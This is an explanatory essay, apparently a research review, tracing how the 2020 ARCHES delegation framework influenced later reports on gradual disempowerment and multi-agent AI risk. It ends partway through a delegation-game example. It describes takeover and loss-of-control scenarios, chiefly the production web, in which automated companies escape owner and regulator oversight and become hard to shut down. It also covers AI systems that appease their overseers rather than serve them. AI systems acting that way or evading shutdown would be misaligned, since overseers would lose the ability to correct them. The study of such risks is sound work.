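# How a 2020 framework of many humans delegating to many AI systems influenced the gradual disempowerment and multi-agent risk reports of 2024 and 2025

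## The 2020 classification by number of humans and AI systems

In 2020 Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Mila institute in Montreal published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on how technical AI research might raise or lower the risk of human extinction. They examined twenty-nine research directions, from tools that reveal the inner workings of a neural network to methods that let rival organisations share control of one system. They organised these directions by how many humans hand over a task and how many AI systems take it on.

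Five years later, two groups of researchers wrote about dangers that no AI system causes alone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in each, without a sudden takeover. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify the ways groups of AI agents can fail, where an agent is a system that pursues a goal with some independence. In 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* critiqued two gradual scenarios, one of them from Kulveit and colleagues, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* cited Hammond and colleagues for seven risk factors, conditions that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. Both 2025 reports cite ARCHES only briefly and credit many other predecessors,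 so it is unclear how much its way of counting humans and AI systems shaped them.

Someone who cites ARCHES may have in mind a part of it other than the classification. The abstract introduces the concept of prepotence and does not mention delegation. Critch and Krueger define an AI technology as prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. The announcement of the report by CHAI, Critch's institute at Berkeley, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), also singles out prepotence. The classification does have its own chapters in a long interview from the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

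### Delegation and its four kinds

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between humans and AI systems as delegation, in which humans who want something done give responsibility for the task to one or more AI systems. They chose this human perspective because describing the same relation from the machine's side, as assistance, can seem to imply that an AI system has a point of view. They wanted arguments that apply to simple tools as well as autonomous agents, so they define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units.

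Critch and Krueger call the party that delegates a stakeholder, which can be one person or an institution united enough for an AI system to model it as one person. Later writers on AI agents more often say "principal" for the person, group or body on whose behalf an agent acts, which means roughly the same thing. Critch and Krueger also use that word in passing. They always give the number of humans before the number of AI systems, with the mnemonic that humans come first in history and in importance. Since each number can be one or many, there are four kinds of delegation.

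| Kind | Who delegates to what | Everyday example | Research directions (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| single/single | one stakeholder to one AI system | A student asks a chatbot to check an essay | 12 |
| single/multi | one stakeholder to several AI systems | A warehouse firm runs a fleet of picking robots | 8 |
| multi/single | several stakeholders to one AI system | The owners of flats in one building share a system that runs the heating | 5 |
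| multi/multi | several stakeholders to several AI systems | Passengers ride in self-driving cars that have to share the road | 4 |

The last column is weighted toward the single/single case, even though the report considers that case insufficient on its own. Part of the imbalance arises because the report discusses a direction that would help in several places under the earliest heading where it is relevant, so the single/single part includes work that also serves the rest. In 2020 there was also more existing research to cite on one user and one machine.

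Counting the AI systems also requires a rule, since a fleet of robots could be counted as one system or many. Critch and Krueger use what they call operational separation. They count several systems when algorithms run on physically or virtually separate computing units, with plentiful communication within each unit and limited communication between units. They advise against treating the whole fleet as a single agent, because that would hide the engineering problem of how much independence each unit should have and how the units should divide the work.

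Researchers already used "alignment" for the single/single case, meaning the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Critch and Krueger accept the word for that case but build their report on "delegation", which they argue generalises more naturally to several stakeholders. Part of their difficulty with "alignment" is that nobody has settled what it would mean for one system to be aligned with several people who want different things. With several systems, the word could mean either that each system serves its own stakeholder or that all the systems taken together are aligned. The first can be true without the second. For example, every car may take its passenger exactly where the passenger wants to go, while the cars together cause a traffic jam that no passenger wanted. Kulveit and colleagues later did the opposite,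 extending "alignment" to cover economies, cultures and states.

Critch and Krueger compared their report with five earlier technical agendas, published between 2014 and 2018. By their account, four of the five do not directly address AI systems that serve more than one stakeholder. In the fifth, a 2015 list of priorities by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, they saw some coverage under the heading of law and ethics. Their comparison covers only research agendas. Individual papers on the subject already existed, including one from 2019 that Hammond and colleagues cite alongside ARCHES.

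### Comprehension, instruction and control

According to Critch and Krueger, humans need three abilities to delegate well. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, through code, data, typed commands or feedback. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down, repairing it or taking it apart.

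Critch and Krueger repeatedly compare delegation to AI with a chief executive, Alice, delegating to an employee, Bob. Alice has to understand how Bob works and what he can do, and explain her wishes in a way he will understand. She also needs to be able to cancel his access to the building or dismiss him if he begins to behave erratically. Critch and Krueger treat control as separate from instruction because unplugging a machine, though arguably just another instruction, overrides every other channel. Some machines have no such plug, including the internet, which nobody owns and nobody could easily switch off by legitimate means.

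Delegation gets harder as the number of humans and AI systems grows, and control is the clearest example. A procedure that safely shuts down one system may be dangerous when it shuts down all of them at once. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can safely take a day off sick but the whole staff cannot do so on the same day. A partial shutdown can be even more dangerous, just as a normally safe takeoff becomes very unsafe if air traffic controllers around the world have stopped work. They list problems like these for one stakeholder controlling many systems but offer no research directions, leaving the next steps to others. Having several stakeholders also makes comprehension harder, because one party may need to understand a system whose owner has a claim to privacy.

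### The multiplicity thesis

Why not solve the case of one human and one system first, and worry about the rest afterwards? Critch and Krueger's answer is that the simple case will not stay simple for long. Suppose a laboratory has built a powerful AI system that does what its one stakeholder wants. They see four ways in which that arrangement can break up:

1. Outside parties seek a share of control. The system could have a large effect on the world, which gives other people and institutions a strong motive to own it or to have a say in its use.
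2. The creators disagree. They may not have been confident of success, or may not have foreseen how the system would work, and so never settled what to do with it. Once it works the stakes are higher, and a team that used to act as one stakeholder splits.
3. The creators sell copies, because duplicating the system for outside buyers brings in money.
4. Rival groups replicate the system's capabilities after seeing what it can do, out of intellectual as well as economic interest.

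The multiplicity thesis is that soon after methods exist that let one stakeholder delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will likely exist for more stakeholders to share control of it, for someone to replicate its capabilities, or both. Pressure from outsiders and disagreements among the creators add stakeholders, which turns single/single delegation into multi/single delegation. Sales and imitation add AI systems. Because the buyers and imitators have their own purposes, the result is multi/multi delegation.

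This is a hedged claim about incentives, not a prediction that the multiplication will happen. Secrecy, law or cost could hold it back in a given case. Critch and Krueger argue for the claim from motives that most readers will recognise, without measurements or case studies of past technologies. Its strongest part is that software is easy to copy. The idea that creators will fall out over what they have made is a plausible guess, but it depends on who they are and what agreements they have signed.

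If the thesis holds, progress on single/single delegation can do harm. Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on one human and one system is welcome because it also helps with more complex kinds of delegation. But if researchers make a breakthrough in single/single delegation while multi/multi delegation remains poorly understood, companies may release several AI systems that each serve their own customers well. These systems would interact, creating a multi/multi situation from the first day. Because the developers designed each system for its user and did not account for the interactions, errors would follow, and if the systems were powerful enough as a group, some of the errors would be safety failures. Society usually learns from a premature release by living through it, but it could not learn from one that caused extinction.

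Competition adds to this, because a laboratory that believes it can make a powerful system obey its owner may become more willing to release it, and its competitors may then hurry as well. Alignment research is still needed, and Critch and Krueger call it the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI systems into society. If a machine cannot serve one person reliably, an arrangement with many people and many machines has little chance. But multi/multi research has to keep pace, because the harm depends on a gap between the two kinds of knowledge. How wide that gap will be at the time of a breakthrough is an empirical question, and Critch and Krueger make no forecast.

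### Whether to prepare early

Someone who accepts the multiplicity thesis may still think that technical work on multi/multi delegation can wait, because people and institutions will coordinate their use of powerful AI systems by ordinary, non-technical means. Critch and Krueger call this view optimistic and cite two precedents in its favour. The Montreal Protocol banned the production of chlorofluorocarbons in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered that these gases damage the ozone layer. An engineering body with no formal hierarchy governs the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

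On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate without technical tools prepared in advance. The evidence is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped to cause a sudden fall in the stock market, and the First World War, when armies met machine guns and mustard gas with outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously. But if polluting industries sped up the most, they could wreck the environment very quickly, and the upheaval could set off attempts to seize power by force. A rapid spread of powerful AI systems, each serving its own user, might destabilize the world in a similar way.

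The disagreement is largely about speed, and the historical cases do not settle it. Fourteen years was quick for a treaty but would be a slow response to a technology that can spread as fast as software. The cases on the other side, a market crash and a war, show that fast or unfamiliar technology can outpace its users, but not that earlier technical research would have helped. Critch and Krueger do not choose between the two views. As a precaution, they consider it wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions, and they state openly that this is a value judgement. They add that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts.

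The case for preparing early is hard to reject in general, but it gives little practical guidance. Early work has drawbacks, and the report discusses possible side effects of each research direction. In several places it warns that methods for cooperation among machines could help to shut people out if they advance faster than methods for cooperation with people. The argument therefore supports preparing some things early, and the choice of which ones matters a good deal.

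### Research directions for several stakeholders

One candidate for early work in the multi/single part of the report is what Critch and Krueger call shareable execution control, which would give each stakeholder control over some aspect of how a system runs. Suppose the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha could grant Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology and receive the same in return. Each would then have less reason to race to be the technology's only owner, and each could limit the other's risk-taking. The simplest version already exists in any computer that requires passwords from several users before it runs a program. More advanced versions would use cryptography or physically divide the parts of a trained AI system among the parties.

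If any party can stop the system and the parties often disagree, the system may be down so often that nobody finds it worth sharing. Once a society depends on the system, anyone who can switch it off can also use that power to make threats. Critch and Krueger would therefore give such access only to secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable, which raises the question of who could revoke it. They also note a conflict between two research directions for oversight committees. One would let committee members deliberate without the AI system's knowledge, and the other would have the system model their deliberations to serve them better.

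Critch and Krueger's most familiar example of multi/multi delegation is road traffic. When two self-driving cars meet, at least four parties are involved: the two cars and their two passengers. Each car must protect its own passenger well enough to keep a customer, while also respecting the other car. With many cars on the road, manufacturers must also prevent jams that no single car causes. Critch and Krueger classify this as social contract learning, by which they mean teaching AI systems to respect the unwritten terms on which people and institutions live together. They value the example because researchers can study it now and car makers have commercial reasons to get it right. They also warn that a solution for cars may not work elsewhere.

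The most mathematical of the multi/multi directions concerns human-compatible equilibria, situations in which nobody has much incentive to replace a human with a machine. Critch and Krueger introduce it with an example in which that incentive is strong. Alice, here a small-business owner, writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she hands over the layout, then the headlines, and finally the writing. Each step is sensible, but together they replace her as the blog's author.

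To make this precise they borrow the notion of a program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs then interact and earn a payoff for each player. The pair is in equilibrium if neither player, on seeing the other's program, would gain by replacing their own. Now let *H* be a human, *Q* an AI system and *P* a program that models how the human makes decisions. The triple (*H*, *P*, *Q*) is a human-compatible equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

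- *P* and *Q* are in program equilibrium with each other.
- The way *P* plays against *Q* is an excellent prediction of the way *H* plays against *Q*.

If both hold, there is some assurance that the human has a stable place beside the machine, but that assurance is only as good as the model *P*.

The conditions could fail if the human is too slow, decides less well than a program would, or earns less trust because nobody can read a human mind the way one can read a program's record of its own workings. A game that rewards only players who prove they are human would meet the conditions, but trivially. For a nontrivial case, Critch and Krueger look to a result Critch published in 2019 about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Programs that can read each other's code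 and prove theorems about it can cooperate in this game. A generalisation of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, lets them do so without endlessly reasoning about each other's reasoning. Critch and Krueger question whether any program that achieves this could still resemble a person, but leave the question open. They offer a definition and a first experiment to try, motivated by the concern that AI systems could otherwise displace people economically.

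### What the classification leaves out

Critch and Krueger study only human extinction. They chose it because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, whereas people could argue endlessly about which futures count as catastrophes. They exclude futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or ends up badly flawed, though they say that many of their methods may carry over to lesser disasters. Their focus on extinction also excludes a world in which people live comfortably but have no say over anything important. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself.

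Stakeholders can be hard to count. Critch and Krueger say that when an institution is united enough to be treated as one stakeholder is "an open research question". Their multiplicity thesis adds to the difficulty because it includes the case of a team that acts as one until its AI system works and then breaks apart. The same laboratory with the same system would then move from single/single to multi/single delegation. The count also leaves out how much power each stakeholder has and how far their interests diverge, so two friends who share a music player and two states that share a weapons system are both multi/single.

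### How to tell whether one text influenced another

An earlier work's influence on a later text can appear in five ways: a citation, a stated relation to the earlier work, shared authors, a shared argument or example, and shared vocabulary.

A citation proves that at least one of the later authors knew of the earlier work and found it worth naming, but not that the work changed anything, since authors often add references after they have formed their view. What a citation supports matters more than its presence. Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES as one of five sources for the claim that AI agents aligned with different actors can still come into conflict when the actors' interests diverge, and the other four would be enough to support it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a recommendation that research should consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting. In the 2020 text, that recommendation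 follows directly from a summary of the multiplicity thesis, which the quotation omits.

A stated relation is better evidence, because the later authors say what they took or how the two works compare. Kulveit and colleagues write that one of the risks in a 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell "matches ours", but two groups can arrive at the same idea separately. Only words such as "we extend" or "we adopt" would establish influence, and authors can be influenced by earlier work without saying so.

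Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others, so the group certainly had access to the 2020 ideas, but the author list does not show which ideas he brought or whether the others took them up. The Hammond report has weaker links, since neither Critch nor Krueger is among its forty-four authors. Jan Kulveit co-wrote both 2025 texts, and in 2020 Critch thanked Michael Dennis, another Hammond co-author, for a conversation of at least three hours.

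A shared argument or example is stronger evidence of influence the more unusual it is. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. This resembles the part of the multiplicity thesis about selling copies, but the footnote cites no source, and the idea is obvious enough that anyone could have thought of it independently. Both texts also cite the same study of the 2010 flash crash, but the event is so well known that the overlap proves little. Coincidence would be much less plausible if a later paper used Alice's blog or the triple of human, model and machine.

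Shared vocabulary is the easiest sign of influence to check, but also the easiest to misread. The terms "multi/multi" and "prepotent" are distinctive enough to suggest a link to ARCHES, while "stakeholder" and "delegation" are ordinary words. The absence of ARCHES's vocabulary is weak evidence against influence, because writers can use an idea under a different name. A writer who sorts AI agents by whether they serve one principal or several is using half of the 2020 classification, whether or not the writer has read it.

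## The scenario of an economy that runs without humans, 2020 to 2024

ARCHES also describes a scenario in which automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers, and people lose the means to protect what they need to live. Critch turned this into a detailed story in 2021, revised the story with Stuart Russell in 2023 and estimated the scenario's probability in 2024. The 2023 version appears in the taxonomy where Kulveit and colleagues found a risk that matches their own. The scenario makes little use of the four kinds of delegation, so later writers could adopt Critch's scenario without the classification.

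### Economic displacement and enfeeblement in ARCHES

The scenario comes from a chapter on how society could make the mistake of deploying AI that humanity cannot survive. Critch and Krueger organise the chapter by what the developers knew and intended. They then describe four social conditions that would make the mistake more likely: unsafe races between developers, economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and a breakdown in discussion of extinction risk.

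Displacement begins with AI systems gradually replacing workers until non-human entities carry out most trade and consumption. Many people would find this bleak, but it does not threaten survival. The danger comes later, when autonomous corporations have outcompeted and replaced all human institutions. Idealistic founders might create the first of these corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Others might move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the rest with raw materials. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, humanity would lose its trade leverage, the ability to influence the corporations by offering or withholding work and purchases.

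Critch and Krueger use two ideas from earlier in their report to argue that such an economy could lead to human extinction. The first is that a self-sustaining machine economy might be prepotent, because it would transform the Earth and nobody could stop it. The second is that humans are fragile. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most changes to the planet would therefore kill people, and a machine economy would change it through the resources it used and the waste it produced. Critch and Krueger allow for one exception, in which the leading corporations coordinate to provide or permit something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what humans produce.

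The argument from fragility is persuasive about a random change, which Critch and Krueger compare to landing on a randomly generated planet. But an economy that grows out of the present one is not random, because it starts with human owners, environmental laws and a breathable atmosphere. The question is whether anything would keep those in place.

Critch and Krueger doubt it because no single decision-making body would have built the machine economy, so nobody would be in charge of making it safe. Their reason concerns the number of developers, not the number of delegating humans and AI systems. They don't label the early stage multi/multi delegation, though they could have, since many owners hand their businesses to many systems. The label would no longer fit by the end of the scenario, when the machines have stopped working for anyone.

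Critch and Krueger discuss enfeeblement more briefly. People might become physically or mentally weaker because AI systems help them too much or interfere with them, for example if machines take over most or all human labour. Displacement could therefore lead to enfeeblement, and people who had lost their skills would presumably find it harder to regain a place in the economy. Weaker people and institutions might also mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health, so that a widespread decline would be noticed. They admit that most research on how the internet and other media affect health is observational, which makes it hard to base policy on.

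### The production web

In 2021, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* used stories to describe how the displacement scenario could lead to human deaths. "Multipolar" is forum jargon for a future with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. An earlier post of his had argued for research on many stakeholders and many agents without describing how anyone would die.

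The main scenario starts with "management assistant" software that reads a company's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that decline to use it fall behind, and soon mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities are trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this increasingly self-contained network the production web. Its companies sell people abundant cheap goods and give the workers they replace generous retirement packages. They also abandon banks for faster digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Lawyers cannot make a case against the companies either, because competition law depends on harm to consumers, who are doing very well. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether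 the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are certain of the answer, they depend on the web's facilities and cannot shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run out.

Critch tells the story four times and changes who does what. In the second version, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Companies move to countries with looser rules, which boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. The fourth version takes little more than a year. Software organisations that trade in a new digital currency grow in number from five on day 30 to dozens by day 60, and they win over the public with free houses, at first 10,000 a day. In the second year they start covering the planet with factories that build more factories.

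The post bases its argument on the fact that all four versions end the same way. Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the group. Changing the whole group's plan may be easier than persuading one friend not to go. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including by humans.

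The same catastrophe therefore has two explanations. One is that many agents each contributed to it and none was mainly responsible. The other is that competition gradually pushed humans out, regardless of which agents were competing. Critch regards the explanations as complementary, like chemistry and biology, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against human marginalisation and extinction. The second suggests weakening the competitive pressure and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch admits that nobody has worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

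The post moves away from the 2020 classification, which counts humans and systems and so draws attention to who delegates to whom. Critch now argues that the outcome hardly depends on such details. He still cites ARCHES, but for its discussion of automation and unemployment, which he describes as a slippery slope toward extinction. He also credits the blogger Scott Alexander, whose 2016 term "ascended economy" describes companies that deal only with one another, need no people and slowly drift away from what humans value. Alexander therefore described the central idea of the production web four years before ARCHES. A later text that describes an economy without people may owe the idea to Alexander, to Critch or to neither.

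### The classification by responsibility in TASRA

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, place the production web in a classification of harms that AI could do to a whole society. The scope is wider than in ARCHES and includes discrimination and misinformation as well as extinction. They sort these harms with a decision tree, a method borrowed from safety engineers, who use such trees to avoid overlooking ways a system could fail. The branches depend on who created the technology, whether the creators were united and what they expected. Critch and Russell note that a classification can cover every case without being useful, as it would if it sorted harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

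The tree closely resembles the one in ARCHES that sorts disasters by what developers knew and intended.

| Question about the creators | ARCHES, 2020 | TASRA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is one team or group mainly responsible? | If not, uncoordinated development | If not, diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they foresee how powerful the technology would be? | If not, unrecognised prepotence | If not, "bigger than expected" |
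| Did they foresee that it would do harm? | If not, unrecognised misalignment | If not, "worse than expected" |
| Did they choose to release it? | If not, involuntary deployment | No separate type; a leak from a laboratory is an example of "bigger than expected" |
| Did they intend the harm? | One type for all voluntary deployment, whether from indifference, malice or confusion | If not, wilful indifference; if so, weaponisation by criminals or by states |

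Critch and Russell do not cite ARCHES, but its tree almost certainly shaped theirs, because Critch co-wrote both texts and the questions in the two trees come in nearly the same order.

The production web illustrates the first type, diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell introduce it with a smaller story in which employers screen applicants with an algorithm that predicts arrests. People whom it rates badly cannot find work, some of them turn to theft, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so its predictions come true. Critch and Russell describe this part of humanity as "disempowered" and ask whether the same could happen to everyone. The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues has "disempowerment" in its title, but the word is too common to show that they borrowed it.

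Critch and Russell give one version of the production web instead of four. They drop the term "robust agent-agnostic process", the digital currencies and the point about competition law. They add freight and logistics to the self-contained network and describe companies that idealistically keep human staff and go out of business. The companies' objective changes from roughly maximising production, in 2021, to a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. The ending is less certain. In the best case, people manage to shut the web down and face decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies and lose, or die before they can organise.

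Critch and Russell also draw comparisons from outside AI. Colonies that once depended on a home nation later revolted against it. People built the fossil fuel industry and now struggle even to regulate it. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. The ants are the closest match to the enfeeblement in ARCHES, because they lose an ability as well as their independence. These cases make it plausible that an industry could escape its makers' control, but none of them involves an industry that can run without people.

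### How competition closes the loop

Critch and Russell's analysis of the story suggests a chain of four steps:

1. Companies automate internally to gain speed. Those that keep people in the process cannot match the prices and turnaround times of those that do not.
2. Automated companies come to prefer one another as trading partners, because a human negotiator on the other side slows down the deal.
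3. The loop closes. Automated companies now supply each other with materials, buildings, power, transport and machines, and can continue without human labour or human customers.
4. The companies lose their commercial reason to protect people. Before the loop closed, they needed workers who could work and customers who could pay.

Throughout, people also fail to agree on when and how much to slow the process. If they did agree, they could stop it at any point before the loop closed.

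The first two steps extend ordinary business behaviour and need few new assumptions. The third assumes much more, since robots would have to mine, build, repair and transport without help. Critch and Russell cite algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison swimmers, as proof that production and consumption can go on without people, but the example shows only that such a loop is possible. The fourth step removes the incentives that come from trade, but owners, courts and governments also constrain companies. Those safeguards must fail too for the scenario to reach its end, which is why the 2021 versions devote so much space to bewildered boards, auditors who learn nothing and countries that compete to loosen their rules.

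The scenario depends more on the number of rival owners than on the number of AI systems. If one owner controlled every automated company, it could keep slow human managers without losing business to anyone. Rivals who all rented the same management software, however, would still feel pressure to let it act alone. The multiplicity thesis helps to explain how the chain begins, since developers who copy and sell a useful system put it into the hands of many competitors. After that, the argument depends on competition, and it matters little whether the competitors use one system or several.

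Critch and Russell use the vocabulary of delegation in discussing "worse than expected" harms, after a story about software that mediates between governments. The software learns to settle short-term disputes in ways that please the staff involved, while the agreements become so complex that the governments cannot manage foreign affairs without it. Critch and Russell then discuss single/single, multi/single and multi/multi delegation, but leave out single/multi. They observe that even a system with one kind of user involves at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. They warn that under multi/multi delegation, separate systems could undo each other's work, and they call for a mathematical framework in which many systems serve many stakeholders. They do not apply these ideas to the production web.

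Critch and Russell's 2023 remedies for the production web come from government. They want regulators to classify and test algorithms as they do food and drugs, and companies to report their use of computing power as they report their use of money. One or more institutions would monitor the worldwide "algorithmic economy" for self-contained production webs and check that humanity could still shut it down or redirect it. These proposals are more concrete than those in ARCHES, which had asked in general terms for coordination mechanisms that keep humans economically relevant. However, an institution monitoring all the world's computing would itself be very powerful, and Critch and Russell leave open whether it should be public, governmental or professional.

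### Whether well-aligned systems would prevent it

The main objection to the production web, raised in replies to Critch's 2021 post, was that owners would have no clear reason to let this happen if every automated company served them well. One critic accepted that competition forces companies to produce and invest as efficiently as possible, but argued that it does not determine how they use the proceeds. An aligned company could automate completely, join the same trading network and still spend its gains as its shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its software would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for factories. An aligned automated chief executive would also tell the board where the economy was heading and ask for help in preventing it. The critic suspected that the story relied on individual systems that did not do what their owners wanted, and a second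 reader agreed. If they were right, the catastrophe would be an ordinary single/single failure.

The story's wording gives them some support. In the 2021 versions, the companies' true objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices, and nobody can say what those objectives are. The 2023 version keeps this detail. None of these versions shows a catastrophe in which every system serves its owner perfectly.

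Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that competition can lower it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and adjusts its decisions to suit the directors. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. Even if the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead, so it is still following instructions. Every board would prefer that all the boards slow down together, but they fail to agree, and Critch notes that antitrust law may stand in the way. He accepted that he should have called this a bargaining failure more often in the post.

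He also warned against treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned". Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but applying it to a company assumes that small errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way. Regular meetings with the board would be one way to correct them, so the calculation adds little unless one already accepts that competition will end those meetings.

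The critic argued that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed about the long run but expected trouble early on, when companies whose only goal was to acquire more resources might quickly outgrow companies that also cared about people. Companies might also find it easier to agree on a simple aim, such as higher production, than on something as complicated as human welfare.

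The second reader suggested instead that people could use systems that serve their owners well to design better methods of cooperation, and that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to rewrite themselves if they thought others might do the same. Solving single/single alignment might then be nearly enough, though this reader also wanted more research. The 2020 classification is useful again here because the argument is about where researchers should spend their time. Critch thought that companies would pay for single/single alignment anyway, and that an additional researcher would do more good by working on how AI-enhanced companies and countries could bargain with and govern one another.

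Critch's reply explains convincingly how owners might give up close supervision, but less convincingly why they would keep doing so once the harm was obvious and they all had a strong reason to stop. The story avoids this problem by having them notice too late. Its plausibility therefore depends largely on how early the damage shows and how long the web remains easy to shut down, and neither the story nor the replies offer evidence on either point.

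### Critch's forecast of industrial dehumanization

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives another reason why some owners might let it happen, which is that they would not mind. He calls the scenario extinction by industrial dehumanization and attributes it to "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. In this scenario, a human economy of healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment withers as a machine economy of mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight grows. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate this and to gain power from it until they die as well.

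Critch puts the probability of human extinction by 2050 at about 85 per cent. Around 35 percentage points of that come from humanity losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level abilities. Another 50 points come from industrial dehumanization after humanity has survived that stage. He places 80 per cent of this second risk, or 40 points, between 2030 and 2040. Those dates are for when extinction becomes inevitable, which could be years before anyone dies of it, and he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He gave the figure as 44 points when he quoted the passage in the replies, but 80 per cent of 50 is 40.

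These numbers are Critch's own judgement. He cites years of AI research and private forecasting practice, but offers no model that others could use to derive the figures. They also depend on AGI arriving soon, which he thought most likely before the end of 2029. He estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel all right about causing human extinction. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which are some evidence that the attitude exists but are not a survey. His proposed remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people, above all healthcare, and he discloses that he has founded a healthcare company.

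In the new version, even perfect obedience would not prevent extinction if enough owners used obedient machines for purposes that left no room for other people, which answers the 2021 objection. But the catastrophe no longer happens against everyone's wishes, as it did in the production web, so the story now has to explain how a small minority prevails. One person who replied to the post pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder task might be getting them to agree that it was coming and what to do about it. Competition could still favour the minority if companies that cared nothing for people grew faster than the rest, but that brings back the 2021 dispute.

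Another reader doubted that industry would cause the deaths, because technology advanced enough to run the economy without people would probably also allow someone to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that an extinction completed within ten years was more likely to come from loss of control, and said that his forecast of industrial dehumanization covered a longer period. The same reader asked how humans could keep laws in their favour once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch answered that they could not. He wrote that, almost by definition, people must retain some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, and he chose healthcare because people are still its final customers.

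## Two works of 2024 on aligned AI systems that fail together

The 2021 dispute over the production web was about whether automated companies could cause a disaster while each served its owner well. Two publications in 2024 took up a more general form of that question. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analysed it mathematically for any number of people who each have one AI agent. Two months later, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) listed it among the unsolved problems of large language models.

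Oliver Sourbut and Lewis Hammond contributed to both 2024 works, and Hammond later led the 2025 report on multi-agent risks. David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, is listed last among the language-model agenda's forty-two authors, in an advisory role. If the 2020 ideas reached Hammond's report through people, these shared contributors are a likely route.

### Control and cooperation

In a delegation game, each of several principals hands a task to one agent. Only the agents act, and they interact with one another. Sourbut and colleagues write the game as (*S*, *u*, *û*). *S* contains every combination of actions the agents could take. For each combination, *u* gives the agents' payoffs, which measure how well the outcome meets each agent's objective, and *û* gives the principals' payoffs.

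Their example has two self-driving cars, each with one passenger. Each car can take the autobahn or a beachfront road, and they slow each other down if they take the same road.

| First car, second car | Payoffs by the cars' objectives | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

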